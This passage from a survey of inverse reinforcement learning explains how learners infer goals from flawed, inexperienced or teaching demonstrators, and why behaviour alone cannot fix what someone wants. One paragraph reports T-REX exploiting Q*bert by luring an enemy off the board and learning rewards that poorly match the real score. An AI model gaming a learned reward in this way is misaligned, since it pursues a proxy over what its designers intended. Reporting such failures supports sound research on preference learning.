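1. The agent picks up a key. The observer still considers all three gems possible.
2. It walks past the door to the red gem, and the observer rules out red.
3. It ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and turns towards the first of the doors that guard the blue gem. Blue becomes the most likely goal.
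4. It uses its only key on that door. It now has no way to reach the blue gem, but the observer still concludes that it wanted blue.

Two other methods misread this run. A version of Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann noise favoured the red gem throughout, partly because red was the quickest to reach. After the agent used its key, no gem was within reach and this method stopped updating. A method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's assumes that the agent can always reach its goal, so after the failure it rated all three gems equally likely, including the red one, which the method had already ruled out. In another failed run, it made much the same mistake as an outcome-only learner when it settled on the yellow gem because that was the only one the agent could still get.

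In a different run, the agent sets off as if for the yellow gem, then turns back to fetch a second key that it needs for the blue one. Soon after the agent turns back, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer rates blue as the more likely goal. The Boltzmann learner continues to rate yellow as more likely, because one step backwards is only a small mistake and a randomly erring agent would make it fairly often. It doesn't treat several steps back in a row as a sign of a new plan.

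The researchers compared these inferences with those of eight people, who judged ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. Across all ten, the correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for the planning model and 0.51 for the Boltzmann learner. On the run where the agent turned back, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. This was a pilot study, and the researchers had designed the runs to include conspicuous mistakes, so it gives little indication of how large the difference would be in ordinary behaviour.

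A model can also agree with people's judgments and still be wrong about the goal. In a larger set of computer-generated runs through the maze, the planning model ranked the true goal first 74% of the time after seeing a quarter of the run, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann learner. After three quarters of the run, the Boltzmann learner was slightly ahead, at 80% to 74%, but it had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers used the test runs to decide which situations it should plan for. When the agent made no mistakes, the method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's got every goal right, while the planning model got 73% to 80%, so allowing for bad planning seems to reduce accuracy when the planning is good.

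Most of the imperfect runs also came from the planning model, so the observer's assumptions about the agent's mistakes were already correct. A better test used five people, who each produced 30 runs in the maze. After three quarters of a run, the observer ranked the true goal first 79% of the time.

### Wrong about how the world works

A person can also plan well from false beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who misunderstand what their actions do, like a driver who brakes on ice as if the road were dry. If we assume the driver understands how the car brakes on ice, the driver seems to want to skid.

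Their method first watches the person do tasks whose goals it already knows. It then looks for the rules of the world under which the person's actions would have made sense. Formally, it assumes Boltzmann rationality, but with each action valued by what the person believes it will do:

value(action) = average over the results the person expects of (reward now + value of what follows)

Ordinary IRL infers the rewards from behavior when the rules of the task are known. Here, the learner is given the rewards and infers the rules the person believes apply. It can then use those rules to infer what the person expected each action to achieve in a new task.

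One task isn't enough to work out what a demonstrator believes. If someone is always heading for the same spot, their actions fit the absurd belief that every button leads straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because a single set of beliefs has to explain them all. It also helps to assume that the person's beliefs aren't too far from reality.

Reddy and his colleagues simulated a user on a grid of 49 squares whose buttons were scrambled, so that the button for "left" might move the user down. Ordinary IRL assumed the user intended the resulting movements and learned the wrong rewards. Their method, which learned the user's beliefs about the buttons first, recovered accurate rewards. In another simulation, the user steered a moving object as if inertia didn't exist, and the method identified that belief. It had 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 tasks, far more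 than most people would give.

Another method that learned the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning them separately. This fits the proof in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what someone wants from how they choose. The tasks with known goals supply the missing information.

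The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people are bad at it. The players behaved as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the method found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. To help them, the method used this finding to work out where the player expected each button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would come closest to taking it there.

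Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. They also agreed more strongly that the craft carried out their intended actions, with an average rating of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 2.75 without help.

This is good evidence that the help was useful, but weaker evidence that the method had identified what the players believed. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. A comparison with help that only slowed the craft would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers had no independent measure of the players' beliefs, and the model used to help each player was based on earlier players' mistakes, so it captured a common misunderstanding more than a personal one.

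### Temptation and ignorance

Evans and colleagues model a person who knows how the world works but may lack a particular fact, such as whether a shop is open, and may not stick to their plans. They model the failure to stick to plans with *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard account of impatience in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and one-day steps, $110 tomorrow counts for only $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days counts for $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

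In their example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose the café is worth 10 and is 7 steps away. A doughnut is worth 6, and the shop on the way is 5 steps away, with another branch 4 steps away in a different direction. At the start, with k = 1, the café counts for 10/8 = 1.25, the nearer doughnut branch for 6/5 = 1.2 and the shop on the way for 6/6 = 1, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the shop on the way, a doughnut counts for its full 6 and the café, now 2 steps away, for only 10/3 ≈ 3.3.

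Anyone who had wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone to the nearer branch. So under Evans and his colleagues' model, either the person acts very randomly, or they want the café more than a doughnut but not enough to resist one at close range. A person who foresees the temptation might take a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, and a learner without a theory of temptation might infer that they love walking.

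In another case, someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the model still gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

More possible explanations also mean more ambiguity. If the longer route passes a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, the person may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model assigns each explanation a probability. It infers the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together, because evidence about one changes the estimates of the others.

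In one experiment, 120 people gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But they had already seen the same person go to the vegetarian café twice, and they chose from a list of explanations that included temptation. The result shows that people find such explanations natural, but not that they would come up with them unprompted or that the explanations are true.

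### Watching someone learn

All of these models assume that the demonstrator's habits and beliefs about how things work stay the same. Someone using a new machine will get better at it, so their early attempts may look quite different from later ones. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found in simulations that a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than one who isn't.

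Their simplest example has two buttons, and each press delivers an apple or a banana. Suppose both buttons give either fruit at random, but a newcomer doesn't know this. An experienced user has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. But a newcomer's reaction to each result is evidence of what they like. If they press the first button, get an apple and press it again, they probably like apples.

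However, the observer has to know that it is watching a beginner. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, each began with a probability of 4%. When the demonstrator was learning but the observer assumed they weren't, the probability of the true reward function was barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did much less harm, and the true reward function still reached 20% or more over a wide range of wrong settings. When demonstrators made few random errors, experienced ones were more informative than beginners, so it still makes sense to let people practise before recording them if the observer has no model of learning. Giles and Chan didn't test any of this on real people.

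### Learning someone's habits from examples

The models described so far need a researcher to decide in advance what kind of mistake people make. People make many kinds, and recent work continues to identify more. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explored the alternative of learning the mistakes from data.

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, collect demonstrations for each possible goal and use imitation learning to train a separate policy on each set. To infer the goal of a new journey from its start, the system checks which policy's actions are closest to the ones it observes.

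In their example, a person's grocery shop is to the north-east and their workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally quick, but the person nearly always goes north first because that route passes through a park. Suppose they start by going east on one in ten trips to the shop and on half of their trips to work. A model based only on distances predicts that they will go east first half the time for either destination, so an eastward start leaves the two goals equally likely. A model that accounts for their habits gives work a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

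In a simulated version of this example, GRAIL identified the goal every time from 20% to 40% of the route, while a method based on optimal behaviour performed about as well as guessing. A harder test had six goals, a simulated agent that made needless turns, and the first 30% of each route as input. The table gives scores that combine precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

| | Agent makes needless turns | Agent takes the shortest route |
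|---|---|---|
| Method that assumes optimal behaviour | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| GRAIL with behaviour cloning | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GRAIL with adversarial imitation | 0.79 | 0.92 |

(In adversarial imitation, a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner trains until the second network can't.) Behaviour cloning does well here because GRAIL uses it to estimate P(behaviour | goal), which the other methods get from a theory of planning. For example, a clone of how someone goes shopping is a good model of their strategy for shopping.

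But it is a model of that strategy in only one environment. Elhadad and colleagues kept the environment's rules fixed, and GRAIL can recognise only goals for which it already has labelled demonstrations. If the person moved house, GRAIL would need new examples, whereas a planner could work out new routes at once. The researchers also programmed in simple habits, and real people's habits may be less consistent.

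### Ranking bad attempts

Someone who can't do a task well may still recognize a good attempt. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) uses this ability to infer a goal that none of the demonstrations achieves.

Suppose a robot's three attempts at running cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, and a person ranks them in that order. A learner that assumes the best attempt was nearly optimal will aim for about 3 metres. A learner that looks for a reward function to explain the ranking may conclude that distance is what matters, in which case 10 metres would be better still. Brown and his colleagues' method, T-REX, trains a network to give each situation a reward so that better attempts get higher totals:

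P(attempt B ranks above attempt A) = exp(total reward of B) / (exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, but, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, it describes how a person judges attempts, not how the demonstrator chose actions. T-REX therefore doesn't model the demonstrator's strategy, and gets the information such a model would provide from the ranking instead.

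T-REX learned from 12 ranked demonstrations of each of eight Atari video games, with the score hidden. It beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. In Breakout, for instance, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. In the eighth game, Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0.

T-REX can score highly without learning a game's real reward. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346 on average, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. Nobody had demonstrated this trick, and its learned rewards matched the real scores poorly. In Pong it learned to reward longer games, presumably because the better demonstrations had lasted longer. Ranking demonstrations rules out many wrong goals, but T-REX can still learn to reward anything that happens to increase with their quality.

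These demonstrations came from partly trained programs and were ranked by their true scores. When paid workers ranked them instead, the workers ordered 59% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. With demonstrations by human beginners, ranked by score, it did so in three of five.

In simulated running tasks, T-REX in most cases did about as well without a ranking as with one, by assuming that later attempts were better than earlier ones. So watching someone improve can show what they are trying to improve at, even without a detailed model of how they learn.

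### Learning from accidents on video

Videos of accidents show both what people were trying to do and how they failed. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019) introduced a large collection of these videos, labeled with the moment each person's action stops going as intended. Some people in the videos carry out a reasonable plan badly, and others have a bad plan.

In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) trained a network on these videos to classify short clips as coming before, during or after that moment. They reasoned that a system trained only on successes cannot separate what people do from what they want. Their network classified 78% of clips correctly, compared with 64% for one first trained to recognise actions on a large collection of mostly successful videos.

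Recognising that something has gone wrong is easier than knowing what the person wanted. To test this, the researchers asked people to describe the goal and the failure in thousands of the videos, and reduced each description to a subject, a verb and an object. They then trained a simple decoder to predict these words from what the network had learned. Its first guess was right for 36% of the words on average, compared with 30% for the network trained on successful actions. A network with random weights also scored 30%, so the decoder could guess many of the words from the typical content of such videos. The test also mixed predicting the goal before the accident with predicting what went wrong afterwards.

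The accident videos therefore seem to help a little with inferring goals. As with Meltzoff's 18-month-olds, it is unclear how much of the inference comes from the failed action and how much from familiar objects and scenes.

### What the learner needs beforehand

Each of these methods gets round the ambiguity of mistakes with information that the others don't use:

| Approach | What it needs in particular |
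|---|---|
| Limited planning (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | A planner that runs out of effort in roughly the way the person does |
| False beliefs about how things work (Reddy and colleagues) | Earlier tasks whose goals the learner knows |
| Temptation and ignorance (Evans and colleagues) | A formula for each bias, and a list of facts the person may not know |
| Learning (Giles and Chan) | The order of the attempts, their results and a model of how the person learns |
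| Habits (Elhadad and colleagues) | Past demonstrations labelled with their goals |
| Ranked attempts (Brown and colleagues) | Someone who can tell better attempts from worse ones |
| Accidents (Epstein and Vondrick) | Labels for the moment when things went wrong |

The best choice depends mostly on what data the system can collect about the person. A household robot could collect examples of its owner's habits over several months. A system that helps a stranger use an unfamiliar machine doesn't have that time, but it could ask the stranger to try a few practice tasks first.

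In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) look for the practice tasks that best expose a person's limits. They use a game in which a player pays to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree, then picks a path through it. They simulate six kinds of player, who look one, two or three steps ahead and can remember either two or five of the rewards they have uncovered.

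When the tree was only two levels deep, all six kinds of player behaved alike, so watching them was no better than guessing. With five levels, the researchers' calculations identified the right kind of player 88% of the time. The researchers also trained a network to predict how informative a tree would be without the lengthy calculations. It ranked the trees correctly, but so did ranking them by size, so the network would be useful only in games where the best choice is less obvious.

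Dubey and colleagues infer players' limits, not their goals, and they tested only simulated players. But their approach could estimate how far ahead a particular person plans, which Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues' observer had to assume. If someone who normally looks three steps ahead used their only key on the first door to the blue gem, an observer would have more reason to wonder whether they wanted the gem.

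## What changes when the demonstrator is trying to teach?

A nurse working alone wipes a vial's stopper quickly and moves on. When a student is watching, she may hold the vial up, wipe the stopper slowly and pause before she picks up the syringe. She does this because she wants the student to notice the wipe, and a quick one is easy to miss. The extra movements would be puzzling if her only goal were to draw up the drug.

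The methods described so far treat demonstrators as if they didn't know or care that anyone was learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, call this doing a task, and contrast it with showing it. Someone who is showing a task picks the behaviour that best separates the true goal from its rivals, even if it takes longer. Their model has three steps:

1. A doer chooses each action by the Boltzmann formula. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions along a route gives P_do(route | goal).
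2. An observer who assumes that she is watching a doer applies Bayes' rule to get P_observe(goal | route).
3. A teacher anticipates the observer's inference and favours the routes that lead her to the right goal:

P_show(route | goal) ∝ P_observe(goal | route)^α

The parameter α (alpha) sets how strongly the teacher favours the more informative route. At α = 0, the teacher picks a route at random.

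Suppose X and Y are the top corners of a small grid, and the demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row. The outer route to X goes sideways and then up. The inner route goes up and then sideways. Going up is also on the way to Y, so someone who wants Y could end up at X by the inner route after a single slip, while the outer route would take two. With invented probabilities and equal priors on X and Y, the three steps give:

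| | Outer route | Inner route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for a doer who wants X | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Probability for a doer who wants Y | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Observer's resulting belief in X | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Choice between the two by a doer who wants X | 53% | 47% |
| Choice by a teacher with α = 1 | 55% | 45% |
| Choice by a teacher with α = 5 | 72% | 28% |

At α = 1 the teacher behaves almost like the doer, and only a determined teacher acts noticeably differently. The formula for the teacher also has no term for effort. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of the model, in which the teacher weighs what the observer will learn against the reward for the task.

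### Walking in circles on purpose

Ho and colleagues tested the model with two experiments. In the first, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner who didn't know the goal would do after seeing their moves.

For two of the goals, the model predicted that teachers would approach from a particular side. In three trials with each of these goals, people who were showing did so 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. People who were showing did this more often even though reaching a goal already identified it. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing took a swerving path more often. They may have wanted to make it obvious that they were heading straight for that goal, a motive the model doesn't capture.

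The second experiment also had 60 participants, of whom the researchers excluded two. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible sets of rules. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points by reaching a yellow tile. People in the showing group also knew that a partner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. They knew they would receive the partner's points as well as their own.

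People who were doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it visited a greater variety of colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. Both groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them any points. People will evidently spend some time on teaching, but this experiment doesn't measure how much reward they would give up for it.

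Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. It inferred the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were doing. Walking back and forth over orange tiles is strong evidence that orange is safe, even if the algorithm can't explain why someone would do it. However, the researchers allowed the algorithm to give coloured tiles only zero or negative value. Without that limit, it might have inferred that walking on orange tiles was rewarding in itself.

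Human observers also benefited from showing. In *Communication in Action*, new participants watched demonstrations of both kinds and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of judging correctly were about 50% higher when the demonstrator had been showing, but only about 14% higher when the experimenters told them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate.

### Why an expert may be a poor teacher

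If people teach differently from how they act, a robot's designers have to decide which of the two they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The rules don't mention teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot will earn more for both of them.

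In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ (theta) to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. The robot assumes it is watching an expert who makes whatever is worth most.

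| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

An expert who considered only her own two items would make two staples. The robot would then infer that she clearly prefers staples, because anyone with θ below 0.5 would do the same. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Making one of each is best for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert who considered only her own items would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

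Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that expert behaviour is not, in general, the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. They also expect experienced users to realise this and adapt their demonstrations to the robot, which would make the robot's assumption about them false.

Simulations tested the idea on a task where a person steers a robot around a map with good and bad areas, and the robot then continues from a random position. A simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A simulated teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that learned from the teacher did significantly better than those that learned from the expert.

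Teaching worked best when the robot expected its teacher to be fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. But if the robot expects perfection, the teacher can't signal which reward function is hers, because many have the same best route.

Solving such a game exactly takes a great deal of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that also works when the person isn't perfectly rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the best solutions had the person teaching and the robot interpreting her actions as teaching, and the person ended up with more reward. But these solutions specify what both players do, and a real person hasn't agreed to follow her part and may have a different idea of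 how to teach.

### Robots that exaggerate

Sometimes the robot has the goal and the person has to infer it. Roboticists call motion *legible* if an observer can infer its goal quickly and confidently, and *predictable* if it is what an observer who knew the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting, since people write a diary in their usual scrawl but take more care over a note for somebody else.

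Predictability and legibility correspond to the two directions of Bayes' rule. A predictable path maximises P(path | goal), while a legible one maximises P(goal | path so far), with more weight on the early part. If a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, the straight path is the most predictable, but it could be heading for either bottle. A legible path first bends away from the other bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate how likely each goal looks from part of a path using essentially the same formula that Huang and colleagues later used to infer why somebody had moved a cracker box.

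In a study with 432 participants, some watched a video of a dot, a robot or a human reaching for one of two objects, and stopped it when they knew which. Legible motion scored 6.75 on a measure that combined speed and accuracy, and predictable motion scored 5.73. Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. The researchers then asked five more people what they expected the robot to do, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object. A robot that plans its motion around an observer's expectations therefore needs a model of what that observer thinks it can do.

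A robot can also exaggerate too much. According to the formula, bending further away from the other bottle always makes the goal clearer. But real observers eventually decide that the robot is broken or is doing something else entirely, and they become less confident about its goal. The formula misses this because it includes only the two bottles as possible goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path may be.

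Later researchers have extended legibility to other kinds of robot behaviour. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, build on planning research from 2020 and earlier to make whole plans legible. Their method judges how clear a plan is by comparing two plans for each possible goal, much as Ramírez and Geffner's does. They found that legible plans are generally less efficient, and that in some tasks a plan can't be made much clearer. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses generative models to produce paths that range from ambiguous to distinct.

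A robot can also use its motion to reveal what it thinks a person wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies assistive systems in which a person steers with a joystick while the robot infers the target and helps. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help doesn't reveal which one the robot has inferred, so the person has to keep steering. In a simulation with 20 people and two targets, participants correctly identified the robot's inference in 54% of trials with ordinary help, barely better than guessing, and in 96% to 99% with legible help, which is meant to reveal that inference.

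In a test with 15 people on a real robot arm, legible help reduced steering effort by 27%, though the task took 12% longer. In the simulation, some people found the strongest setting too assertive. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Its mistake would be easier to see, but it would also pull harder in the wrong direction.

Being clear about the goal doesn't help if the observer needs to know something else. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports a study in which 45 people repeatedly walked past a robot in a hallway 2 metres wide. In one condition, the robot's motion signalled which end of the hallway it was heading for. People rated this robot 4.62 out of 9 for competence, not significantly different from the 5.05 they gave a robot that signalled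 nothing. Anyone could see which end the robot was heading for, but people needed to know which side it would pass them on.

Two robots that signalled a side, and adapted it to where the person was walking, scored about 5.7 for competence. A robot that signalled a random side scored 5.05, although people walked more smoothly around it than around the robot that signalled nothing. So a clear signal made passing easier, but people rated the robot as more competent when it also took account of them. In a second study of 45 people, Goyal and colleagues found that legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, though their ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

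### Messages in the furniture

People can also leave a message in how they arrange things, and the reader sees only the outcome. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, asked 60 people to put identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze so that a stranger could tell which door each key opened. Another 50 people saw these arrangements and rated which key opened which door.

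The researchers compared two models of the designers. In one, the designer puts each key where it will save the user the most walking. In the other, the designer also considers what the user will infer from the key's position. The first model's predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with people's choices, compared with 0.95 for the second.

In one maze, a key lay on a tray equally far from both doors, so distance alone would give each door a 50% chance of being the one it opened. People favoured door 2, because a helpful designer would have put door 1's key on one of the trays on the left, where it would have clearly indicated door 1. They were reasoning about an option the designer had not chosen, as the onlooker did when the guest ignored the juice.

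For the users, the second model had a much smaller advantage, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.91 for distance alone. Everyone also knew that a person had designed the room to help them. In an ordinary house, someone may have left a key on the middle tray on the way to the phone, and a visitor who applied the same reasoning would mistake its position for a message.

### Which mistake costs more?

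A learner can make two kinds of mistake about whether a demonstration is meant to teach. It may treat a teaching demonstration as ordinary work and mistake a gesture for a preference, for example by concluding that a nurse who holds a vial up to the light to show it to the learner likes to hold vials that way. It may also treat ordinary work as teaching and see messages in routine actions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake is worse.

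In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, someone who only wants to reach the goal is equally likely to use either, but someone who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that grass is forbidden, then sees the person use the pavement. Its belief rises to 67% if it assumes the person is a doer, but to 100% if it assumes she is a teacher, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is a mistake if the person was a doer who happened to take the pavement.

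One way to score the robot is to square the difference between the probability it gives and the truth, so that 0 is perfect. Averaged over both possible rules about the grass, the errors are:

| The person is | The robot assumes teaching | The robot assumes doing |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0 | 0.06 |
| Doing | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Mistaking doing for teaching gives an error of 0.25, and mistaking teaching for doing gives 0.06. Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake is always at least as bad as the second in any task where the person and the robot share the same aim. When the person is just doing the task, a robot that assumes this performs at least as well as one that assumes teaching. If the person then starts teaching, the robot that assumes doing should perform at least as well as before, because the teacher chooses what to show based on how that robot will interpret it.

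The proof supports assuming that the person is doing the task, not teaching it, if the goal is to avoid the worst case. It doesn't show that this assumption is better on average, because a robot that correctly assumes teaching does best of all. In the grass example, assuming teaching reduces the error by 0.06 if the person is teaching and increases it by 0.08 if they are just doing the task, so it lowers the average error when the chance that the person is teaching is above about 60%.

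When Milli and Dragan tried both assumptions on the data from the coloured tiles, even this advantage disappeared. When people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the one that assumed doing, although the difference wasn't significant. One reason may be that people teach in different ways, and some don't teach at all. The model of doing was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were doing the task, but the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were showing it.

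In a simulation where 30% of the supposed teachers were only doing the task, the robot that assumed teaching became about ten percentage points less accurate, falling to 90%. The other robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the robot that assumed teaching was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also have differed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

A more accurate model of people might not solve this. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still lead to worse inferences about goals. But in the example they use for the proof, the better predictor leads to worse inferences only because the robot also assumes that two goals are equally common when one is twice as common as the other.

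These results favour assuming that people are doing rather than teaching, but they come from a setting that suits that assumption. The robot considered only eight possible sets of rules, and in all of them a coloured tile was either harmless or bad. Like the standard IRL algorithm, it couldn't have inferred that people loop over orange tiles because they like them. The proof has a similar gap. It assumes that teaching never makes things worse for a robot that assumes people are doing, which would be false if a teacher's gestures looked like preferences.

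A robot doesn't have to assume in advance whether the demonstrator is teaching. Ho and colleagues also modelled an observer who is unsure about this and infers it along with the rules. In this model, people in the showing group came out as more likely to be trying to inform the observer, so demonstrations contain some evidence of whether they are meant to teach.

The robot could also ask whether the person is teaching, or use what it knows about the situation to judge. The people who put on a headset to guide Zandonati and colleagues' robot arm knew they were giving a demonstration, although the system treated their movements as simply doing the task. A household robot that watches someone make breakfast has much less reason to think it is being taught.

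## Can behaviour alone settle what a demonstrator wanted?

A household robot could watch its owner make breakfast every day for ten years, learn to predict every move and still not know what the owner wanted. If the owner plans well, several reward functions can explain the same breakfasts, though watching the owner in other kitchens will rule many of them out. More watching doesn't help if the robot doesn't know how the owner chooses actions to get what they want.

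### Many reward functions for one rational agent

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the ambiguity that Ng and Russell encountered as fundamental. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change how a person ranks their options. Ambiguity becomes a problem when two reward functions agree in one setting and disagree in another.

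Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to a person by 0.9. Suppose we also add to their real rewards a bonus of 4.5 for entering the kitchen, a penalty of 0.5 for each further step they stay there and a penalty of 5 for leaving. If they enter and leave at the next step, the additions total 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If they stay forever, the discounted penalties for staying total 4.5, which again cancels the bonus. The additions cancel on every route that starts outside the kitchen, so they never change which route is best, and an observer can't tell whether they are part of what the person wants. Researchers call such additions *potential shaping*.

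Watching people in a different house can expose these bonuses and charges. Suppose the observer has attached the bonus to turning left in the hall, because left leads to the kitchen. In a house where left leads to the garden, someone who really valued turning left would collect the bonus without the later charges, and so would turn left more often than other people. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from choices. It cites a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine an agent's rewards, up to a constant, if the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in each. However, the proof assumes that the agent's strategy is known.

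### Tea over coffee

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. Three very different agents would do the same:

| Agent | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes what it values most |
| Self-defeating | 0 | 1 | Reliably takes what it values least |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always takes tea |

A helper should bring tea to the rational agent and coffee to the self-defeating one, and it doesn't matter which drink the agent acting from habit gets. Offering more choices doesn't reveal which agent is which. If the rational agent takes juice when the tea runs out, a self-defeating agent with exactly opposite values does too, and a habit can include taking juice on days without tea.

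In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They treat a strategy, or planner, as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Their no-free-lunch theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

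The theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation would not help. The result depends on the assumption that any planner is possible.

Such an observer can't hedge very well either. Suppose each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. If the person loves coffee and hates tea, a robot that brings tea could do 2 points worse than one that brings coffee. Tossing a coin to choose the drink still gives an expected loss of 1 in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier proof that, whatever a robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

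### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the truth

Scientists usually escape results like this by preferring simple explanations. After all, a person who reliably defeats their own aims sounds like a contrived idea. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be:

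- The person values nothing, and their planner always gives out the observed policy.
- The person gets 1 point for doing exactly what they do in each situation and 0 for anything else, and takes whatever pays most at once.
- The person loses 1 point for doing exactly what they do, and takes whatever pays least at once.

If the person gets a point for whatever they do, nobody ever makes a mistake, and the dinner guest wanted to break the cork.

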